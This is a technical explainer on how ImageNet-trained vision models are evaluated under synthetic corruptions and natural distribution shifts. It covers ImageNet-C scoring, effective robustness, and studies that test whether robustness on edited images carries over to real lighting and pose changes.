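# Distribution shift in ImageNet-trained vision models: synthetic perturbations versus real lighting and pose changes

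## ImageNet classifiers and the two kinds of changed test image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Many of the best-studied classifiers are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, and they do very well on other photographs from the same collection. They do worse when, for example, the light is poor, an object lies on its side, or there is fog in front of the camera. A *distribution shift* is any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on.

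Researchers can measure how much a shift lowers accuracy in two ways. They can edit images that already have labels, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, which produces a *synthetic shift*. Or they can collect new photographs or video frames in a different way and leave them unmodified, which produces a *natural shift*. Editing is far easier, and most robustness research has relied on it, but the results may not predict how well a model handles real changes. This is least certain for lighting and *pose* (the orientation of an object relative to the camera), because those change in the scene itself, while an edit alters the finished picture.

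### What the standard test measures

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full ImageNet collection. Robustness research mostly uses a smaller set that the organisers fixed for an annual competition. It has 1,000 classes, unchanged since 2012, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Most of the classes are objects and animals, and 120 are dog breeds. "ImageNet classifier" usually means a model trained on those roughly 1.2 million training photographs to choose among the 1,000 labels.

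*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper that introduced the VGG networks, uses the two usual scores, top-1 and top-5 error. Top-1 error is the proportion of images that the model labels wrongly. Top-5 error is the proportion for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is 100% minus the top-1 error, and random guessing would reach 0.1%. Because the organisers keep the test labels private, most papers report results on the 50,000 validation images instead. *Standard accuracy* therefore nearly always means top-1 accuracy on all or part of the validation set.

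*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

The winners earned those figures on photographs that were not used in training, which is the normal safeguard in machine learning. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The goal is to know the error rate over the whole distribution the photographs came from. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers measure the error on a sample and assume the two are close. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point. But this argument applies only to new images from the same distribution.

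ImageNet's builders entered the class names into image search engines, in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each result showed the right object. They gathered the validation and test photographs in the same way, so the habits of people who post photographs online affect both the training and test images. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that these sites hold pictures people wanted to share, which makes many rotations, backgrounds and lighting conditions less common. If nearly every chair in the training photographs stands upright in decent light, so does nearly every chair in the test photographs, and a model can score highly even if it fails to recognise chairs that are poorly lit or have fallen over.

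Small differences in how test images are collected can change an ImageNet classifier's accuracy. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, and the models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, far more than the margin of error.

### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

To make a synthetic test, one takes a labelled photograph, runs an editing function over its pixels, keeps the old label and checks whether the model still returns it. A toucan with fog drawn over it is still a toucan. The standard benchmark of this sort is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They use *corruption* for a non-adversarial edit, one that takes no account of the model under test, and they chose 15 types in four families:

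- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive. That makes 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 validation photographs, or 3.75 million test images. Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply four extra types, one per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

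Several of the corruptions are related to light. Gaussian noise can appear in photographs taken in the dark, brightness varies with daylight, and contrast depends partly on the lighting. But none of the 15 corruptions moves the light source or turns the object. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, includes short sequences in which the picture gradually rotates or tilts, but tilting a flat picture can't show a side of the object that the camera didn't capture.

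Scoring needs some care, because the corruptions differ in difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich handle this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the competition in 2012. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error of the model on that corruption is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

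and the *mean Corruption Error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

Take ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from the family that won in 2015 and a common reference model ever since. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities and ResNet-50's averages about 70.9%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.80, a Corruption Error of 80. The same calculation for four of the corruptions looks like this, with ResNet-50's average errors worked back from its published scores:

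| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, average error | ResNet-50, Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | about 71% | 80 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | about 74% | 89 |
| Fog | 81.9% | about 54% | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | about 32% | 57 |

ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7. This means that its error rate on corrupted images is, on average, about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong.

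ResNet-50 has a lower error than AlexNet on clean photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%, so a lower error on corrupted images does not by itself show that it is more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore give a second score, the Relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error and compares only the increases. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1, a ratio of 1.04. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's Relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, even though the first score shows a large improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent progress in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet was progress in ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) later addressed the same problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with a measure called effective robustness,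 which compares a model's accuracy under shift with what its standard accuracy predicts.

### Adversarial perturbations

The other common synthetic test is adversarial. The tester uses the model itself to find a small change to the image that will make the model fail. A colour photograph is stored as three numbers per pixel, and the tester may change any of them as long as the size of the overall change stays within a limit. Such a change is called "$\ell_p$-bounded", where $p$ determines how its size is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, no single number may change by more than a set amount. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image must stay below the bound.

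The limits are typically tiny. The larger $\ell_\infty$ bound that Taori and colleagues used is 2/255, so each colour value can change by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their larger $\ell_2$ bound is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about a third of one step per value, although an attacker would normally concentrate it where it increases the model's error most. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the image in the direction that raises the model's error and brings it back within the limit whenever it exceeds it.

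A corruption benchmark thus measures average performance over edits that are the same for every model, while an adversarial test measures something close to the worst case for one model. The worst case matters for security, but its relevance elsewhere is less clear, since such carefully fitted patterns are unlikely to occur naturally. *Adversarial training*, which means training a model on adversarially perturbed images, is nonetheless among the most studied attempts to make classifiers robust in general.

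### The natural test sets

Six collections of unmodified images supply most of the evidence on natural shift for ImageNet models.

Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection process to create ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. ObjectNet, by Barbu and colleagues, has 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the object's rotation, the camera's viewpoint and the room. It covers 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

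Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*) built two test sets from video, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Together they contain 3,139 short runs of neighbouring frames that human reviewers judged to look alike. In the stricter form of the test, a model gets credit for a run only if it labels every frame correctly, so one wrong label among about twenty frames counts as a failure.

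Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded large numbers of photographs, discarded those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images in 200 classes from the rest. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys and sculptures. The original ImageNet annotators were instructed to exclude such pictures.

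These sets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, and only ObjectNet varies pose on purpose.

### Why edited images became the usual test

Natural test sets are few largely because they take so much labour to build. For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 images, of which about 48% were discarded, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. At the reported minute and a half per object and $10 an hour, the photography alone would have taken about 2,400 hours and cost about $24,000, before any checking. Shankar and colleagues had four annotators review 71,660 pairs of video frames. For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, 81,413 downloaded images yielded 80 photographs.

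ImageNet-C needed a script and a set of images that already had labels. Anyone can run the script again and get the same kind of test, on other datasets too, and can turn one corruption up or down while leaving everything else in the picture alone. With new photographs the light, the background and the object itself tend to change together, and somebody has to decide afresh what each picture shows. The edited image keeps its old label. (This advantage weakens at the highest severities, where the label is still known but there may not be much left of the object.)

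Synthetic tests remain in regular use. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tests a new training method on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, which apply ImageNet-C's approach to smaller image collections. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained models to withstand the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, transferred that robustness to other models, and tested those models on the four extra corruption types. They present the method as a way to help deploy safe AI systems "in the wild", but the robustness results supporting that claim come from edited images.

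Hendrycks and Dietterich had already taken that step from edited images to the world in 2019, when they wrote that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are numerous and varied. This was a reasonable hope, since a model that can recognize a toucan through fog, blur and static has presumably learned something about toucans that does not depend on fine pixel detail. That might help it recognize the bird when the pose or lighting changes, but the model might also have learned only to ignore static, which would not help with either change.

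Researchers disagree about whether a training method that makes a classifier more accurate on edited images also makes it more accurate on real photographs taken in different light or from a different side. Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, conclude that gains on synthetic shifts mostly do not carry over to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, conclude that gains do carry over when the real change resembles the edit, as with altered textures or real blur, but not otherwise. There is also a case, based largely on the models Taori and colleagues tested, that this disagreement matters less than a model's training data, because larger and more varied data was the only thing they found that helped on several natural shifts.

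## How to measure robustness apart from accuracy

Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. If a researcher adds a robustness technique and a larger network at the same time, a rise in shifted accuracy can't be attributed to one or the other. Relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting a model's error on the clean originals from its error on the corrupted versions. It can't be applied to new photographs, such as one of a chair lying on a kitchen floor, because they have no clean originals.

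Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first has a standard accuracy of 80% and reaches 75% on the shifted test set, while the second drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but they would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points under the shift and the second loses 14.

The size of the drop in accuracy between the standard and shifted test sets is not enough to rank models by robustness, because it also depends on standard accuracy. A program that guesses at random has no drop, because it is equally bad on both test sets. It is more useful to compare a model's drop with the drop expected from an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy.

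### Effective and relative robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the standard accuracy of model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted test set. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model whose standard accuracy is $x$. *Effective robustness* is the difference between actual and expected shifted accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

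An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero, whether it is AlexNet or something far more accurate. *Relative robustness* concerns the effect of a robustness intervention on a particular model. If $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ is the same model without it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Both numbers are in percentage points.

$\rho$ depends on the baseline $\beta$, which Taori and colleagues estimate separately for each shifted test set. They use only their 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual 1,000-class training set with no technique aimed at robustness. Models with robustness interventions or extra training data therefore don't affect the baseline used to judge them. If the shifted set covers fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues compute standard accuracy on the matching classes.

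They then put both accuracies on a logit scale and fit a straight line. The logit of an accuracy $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With a fitted slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

The scale matters because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages must fail somewhere. The logit scale stretches both ends of that range, so a rise from 50% to 60% covers the same distance as a rise from 90% to 93.1%. This fits the common experience that accuracy is hardest to improve when it is already close to 100%.

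The line fits very well on ImageNetV2, where $r^2$ (the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for) rounds to 1.00. It is 0.95 on both ObjectNet, where pose varies by design, and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Taori and colleagues attribute the lower value of 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust mainly to a poor match between its categories and ImageNet's.

Even on ImageNetV2, ordinary networks scatter around the line. GoogLeNet is 1.0 point above it, and a standard ResNet-50 is 0.8 points below. Two other plain ResNet-50s in the testbed, with nearly the same standard accuracy, are 0.4 and 0.6 points below. So if a model trained with a new technique has a $\rho$ of half a point on ImageNetV2, the technique may well have had no effect on robustness.

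### Why a useful intervention needs both to be positive

Here is an invented example. Suppose that on some shifted test set the baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.5$$

A model with a standard accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.153. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.653, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 65.8%. Suppose the model does reach 65.8%, so its $\rho$ is zero. A robustness intervention then lowers its standard accuracy to 70% and its shifted accuracy to 62%. The line predicts 58.6% for a model with 70% standard accuracy, so $\rho$ is now +3.4 points. But shifted accuracy was 65.8% before the intervention, so $\tau$ is −3.8 points. The model now loses less accuracy under the shift, but it is less accurate on both test sets than it was before.

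A useless change to a model can easily produce a positive $\rho$. For example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that one can replace a normal model's answers with random labels on a random share of the images. Doing this to half of the images in the invented example raises $\rho$ to +5.8, higher than the intervention raised it, but halves shifted accuracy.

| Invented model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line's prediction | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
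|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 0 | n/a |
| With the intervention | 70% | 62.0% | 58.6% | +3.4 | −3.8 |
| Original, guessing on half the images | 38.1% | 32.9% | 27.1% | +5.8 | about −33 |
| Larger network on the same line | 80% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 | +5.0 |

Replacing some of a model's predictions with random guesses can make it look more robust. On ordinary axes, this moves its accuracies on the original and shifted test sets towards chance along a straight line. The baseline, which is straight only on the logit scale, curves below that line, so the model ends up above the baseline.

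On the video test sets, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had a positive $\rho$ on average and a negative $\tau$, the same pattern as the hypothetical intervention.

A positive $\tau$ is not enough either. The larger network in the table gains 5 points on the shifted images, but the line predicts all 5 from its higher standard accuracy. Miller and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to improve shifted accuracy. They add that a technique that works this way should be compared with other ways of raising standard accuracy, such as better architectures and training schedules. A technique adds robustness separate from standard accuracy only if it raises shifted accuracy and also moves the model above the line.

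### The reviewers' doubts, and the bend in ImageNet-A

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues agreed that robustness measures should control for accuracy, but was not convinced that fitting a line to a large collection of models was the best way to do it. The reviewer also found the procedure cumbersome. This is less of a problem in practice because Taori and colleagues released their code and data, and adding a model takes only a few lines of code.

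The reviewer's question about $\tau$ is harder to answer because $\tau$ requires a comparison with "the same model without the intervention", and the definition does not specify which model that is. For a ResNet-50 trained on extra noise, the obvious choice is a ResNet-50 trained without it. If the intervention is a new architecture, there may be no equivalent model. Taori and colleagues report $\tau$ mainly for variants of ResNet-50, where the comparison makes sense. Even there, $\tau$ can change by up to 0.4 points on ImageNetV2 depending on which of the three plain ResNet-50s mentioned above is the baseline.

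The reviewer also noticed that the straight line bends for ImageNet-A. The bend arises because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it (0.5% for 200 classes), presumably because most of the images they could have recognised were ones that ResNet-50 also recognised, and those were excluded. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fit one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it, because a single line would give models a high or low $\rho$ merely because of which side of the bend they were on.

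A future test set might fit neither shape. Another reviewer thought the doubt about the fit was valid but not fatal. The line predicted well on every natural test set except ImageNet-A, and a test set on which it failed might be interesting for that reason. This seems right, but it means researchers should use $\rho$ only after looking at the scatter plot, because $\rho$ can still be calculated when the fit is bad but is then a poor measure of robustness.

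### How far the line holds

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern well beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 trained models. Much of their work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, its corrupted version. They use the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does. A selection of their results:

| Training data | What changes in the test | $R^2$ | Models |
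|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a repeat of the collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Edited brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Rendered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
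| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changes in training also moved models along the line and almost never off it. This was true for networks of different sizes, networks trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, and networks tested after each pass through the training images. The same held for simulated fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

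Two rows in the table are especially relevant to lighting and pose. The rendered-object test changes the lighting in the scene before rendering the image, and the line holds well. However, it covers only 39 models, which estimate an object's pose instead of naming it, and texture changes along with the lighting. The wildlife-camera photographs are real, and the cameras differ in angle, lighting and background. For models trained from scratch, this is the loosest fit in the table, though it can't be attributed to any single factor. Still, the very high figure for ImageNetV2 doesn't guarantee an equally good baseline when viewpoint and lighting change.

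Why would there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $a$, multiplies their spread by $c$, and pushes their centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly affects which side a point falls on. Only the scaling matters, and it affects every classifier alike:

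$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, and the approximation error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The theory is only a starting point because real photographs do not follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, but it partly explains the exceptions. An attacker who knows the model chooses the direction of the shift instead of drawing it at random, so adversarial tests need not follow a line. Extra training data might contain information about the direction of the shift, and a model trained on it could then sit above the line.

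A shift that changes the shape of the data distribution should also break the linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. With ordinary Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10, $R^2$ is only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Gaussian noise is one of the standard corruptions, so this makes it harder to use a single baseline for all synthetic tests, although they report that the corruptions give more linear trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

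### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

Of the cases Miller and colleagues report, the linear trend between accuracy on familiar and shifted data fails worst on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour, and the shifted test uses a hospital absent from the training data. Among models that score 95% on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranges from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so there is no trend line from which to measure robustness.

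Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied little, so the researchers also trained classifiers with a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of accuracy and made the downward trend obvious.

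Teney and colleagues explain that a model can rely on misleading features, such as the background. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a model that relies on the background will gain accuracy on similar photographs and lose it on a test set where the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass. More training can strengthen that reliance. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that adding one misleading feature can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on shifted data.

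Larger studies may have missed these downward trends because they compared only finished models from many different starting points. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. They also found inverse trends, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

A baseline built from finished ImageNet models may leave out the most robust models, because researchers who choose models for their standard accuracy may discard them before the comparison begins. However, Miller and colleagues tested unfinished models on CIFAR-10.2 and several other shifts, and found that they fell on the line relating standard to shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues place ImageNetV2 at the mild end of an informal scale, where the two accuracies rise together, and expect this pattern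 to become less reliable as shifts grow larger and more features become misleading. Their results do not overturn the ImageNetV2 baseline, but they make it unsafe to assume an upward line for a new and larger shift, which a large change of pose or lighting might be.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on the original data rises. The paper proves a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under these conditions. A large web collection could plausibly have both problems, but the result does not establish that ImageNet models are affected.

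*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on familiar images and on shifted ones. Where accuracy follows a line, this agreement tends to follow one too. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a researcher could check whether a baseline is likely to hold before paying people to label new photographs.

### Models with different training data

Robustness is also harder to compare when the models were trained on different datasets. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models are CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text and can then label a picture by matching it with class names.

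When standard accuracy is measured on ImageNet, the YFCC models mostly lie above the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, so they look more robust. When Shi and colleagues instead measured standard accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, using the same models and shifted photographs, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

This happens because each group is at a disadvantage on the test that matches the other's training data. A YFCC model scores lower on ImageNet than its general ability would suggest, so the line gives it a low predicted score, which it easily exceeds. Part of its apparent robustness therefore comes from its unfamiliarity with the test used to set the baseline.

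Their remedy is to use both home tests at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on one and $y$ its accuracy on the other, the prediction becomes a plane:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

They fit the plane to models trained on each collection and to models trained on mixtures of the two. The effect is largest in the comparison between ImageNet and LAION, another collection of pictures and text from the web. That comparison includes 107 models in all. ImageNet-Sketch, in the table below, is a test set of drawings.

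| Shifted test set | $R^2$, ImageNet baseline only | $R^2$, both baselines | Average $\rho$ of LAION models, ImageNet only | Average $\rho$ of LAION models, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

The LAION models' apparent advantage of more than nine points disappears on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. They keep a small advantage on ObjectNet, the set that the plane fits worst.

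Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because a plane has one more adjustable parameter than a line and was fitted partly to the LAION models. Better evidence comes from models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit. For LAION-trained CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project, average $\rho$ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so the second baseline explained most but not all of the advantage.

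The plane may control for too much. A test set drawn from LAION contains all sorts of web pictures, so doing well on it may already require some of the robustness that $\rho$ is meant to detect. Shi and colleagues assume that the two home tests are closer to each other than to the shifted test, which is more plausible when the shifted test consists of drawings than when it is ImageNetV2. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data. They also acknowledge that the "shifted" test sets may not differ much from the training data of models trained on huge web collections.

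This affects only whether a model's correct answers on shifted images should be credited to robustness. Shi and colleagues do not intend the plane to replace the single line for models that share a training set, so the ImageNet baseline remains a reasonable way to judge a robustness technique applied to an ordinary ImageNet model. The doubt mainly concerns comparisons with models trained on other data, including the 30 in the testbed of Taori and colleagues that used substantially more data than the standard training set.

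## The case that synthetic robustness does not carry over

A measure that separates robustness from accuracy can show whether the models that are most robust on edited images are also most robust on real ones, but only if many models are tested on both. In 2020, Taori and colleagues assembled such a testbed, with about a billion individual predictions, and described it as 100 times larger than earlier ones. They found "often little to no transfer of robustness" from the synthetic shifts in use at the time to natural ones.

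### The models and the test conditions

The paper's main text divides the 204 models into 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data, but these add up to only 194. The model-by-model list in the appendix has 88 standard models and the same numbers in the other two groups, for a total of 204. Eight of the 88 are ResNet-50s trained on only part of ImageNet. The main text may leave these out, which would explain all but two of the ten missing models.

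The makeup of the 86 interventions matters more. Twenty-seven are the same architectural change, a low-pass filter that makes a network less sensitive to small shifts of the image, applied to nine networks in three filter sizes. Fourteen more are ResNet-50s trained on corrupted images. The rest include several forms of adversarial training and some data augmentation methods, such as AugMix and DeepAugment, which edit the training images in varied ways. A few come from work on rotating the flat image, which is about the closest any of the 86 comes to a change of pose.

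Most of the 213 conditions are corruptions, which come in 20 kinds, 18 of them in two versions, each at five severities. Taori and colleagues also include four adversarial attacks and a version of ImageNet repainted in the style of artworks. Their seven natural shifts come from five collections. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A supply one each. The two video collections supply two each, one measuring accuracy on a single "anchor" frame per video and the other on the worst frame among up to 20 neighbours of that anchor.

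On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the baseline trend fits the standard models closely ($r^2$ of 1.00 and 0.95). Models with robustness interventions mostly stay near the trend too, so their effective robustness $\rho$ is small. On corrupted or adversarially attacked images, many of these models score far above the trend.

### The correlations

To compare the two kinds of robustness, Taori and colleagues plot each model's $\rho$ on a synthetic test against its $\rho$ on a natural one, excluding the standard models because they define the baseline. They then compute the Pearson correlation $r$ over these points. The value of $r$ would be 1 if the points lay exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there were no linear relationship.

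| Natural test set | $r$ with average over corruptions | $r$ with average over attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

(A second table in their appendix gives slightly different values, for example 0.06 instead of −0.01 for ObjectNet and corruptions. None of the differences changes the picture.)

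Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6% for corruptions and ImageNetV2. The share is close to zero for ObjectNet, the only one of these datasets designed to vary pose, and models that resist attacks do slightly worse there than their standard accuracy predicts. Both correlations are also close to zero on ImageNet-A. The video frames need separate treatment because the shared variation there is as high as 37%.

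A low correlation means that $\rho$ on corrupted images is a poor predictor of $\rho$ on new photographs across this collection of models, but particular techniques could still carry over. The calculation pools up to 116 models of different kinds, which can obscure a relation that holds within one group. On ImageNet-R, for example, the correlation with corruption robustness is 0.35 over all the non-standard models, but 0.76 over those whose intervention is neither adversarial training nor extra data.

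The correlation of 0.24 may understate a real but faint relation, because $\rho$ varies little on ImageNetV2. In the published table it runs only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and plain ResNet-50s differ from one another by 0.4 points by chance. Chance differences of that size pull any correlation towards zero. Even if the relation is real, it gives little reason to use corruptions as a guide to ImageNetV2, because hardly any intervention made much difference there.

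If the 116 models were independent, a correlation of 0.24 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.40, which excludes zero. The estimate is somewhat less precise than that because the models include 27 variants of one filter, which are not independent evidence. The relation on ImageNetV2 appears weak, but the testbed can't show whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.4.

Even a high correlation between synthetic and real robustness would not show that training a model to do better on synthetic corruptions improves it on real shifts, because some third property of the models could raise both. An average over corruptions can also hide differences between the individual results. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths and found that the ranking of models can change from one strength to another.

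### One network trained in several ways

The table below uses the appendix's per-model results to compare ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. The average corruption accuracy covers all the corruptions in the testbed at all five severities.

| How the ResNet-50 was trained | Standard accuracy | Average corruption accuracy | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13% | 41.59% | −0.77 |
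| Ordinary training, another copy | 76.14% | 42.13% | −0.36 |
| AugMix | 77.54% | 50.78% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66% | 53.91% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.82% | 58.29% | −0.08 |
| Four of the ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.72% | 51.80% | +0.05 |
| Motion blur only | 67.46% | 38.71% | +1.49 |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 62.42% | 32.37% | +0.53 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises average accuracy on synthetic corruptions from 41.59% to 58.29%, a gain of 16.7 points, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. The network's $\rho$ on the ImageNet-C corruptions is 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points of the ResNet-50 trained directly on four of those corruptions.

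On ImageNetV2, $\rho$ is −0.77 for the first ordinary network and −0.08 for the network that has learned to handle a great deal of noise and blur. The gain is 0.69 points over the first ordinary network but only 0.28 over the second, which differs from the first only in ways that were not being tested. Because standard accuracy also fell by 0.31 points, the gain in raw accuracy on ImageNetV2 is smaller still. Recht and colleagues found that models lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the network has recovered very little of that loss.

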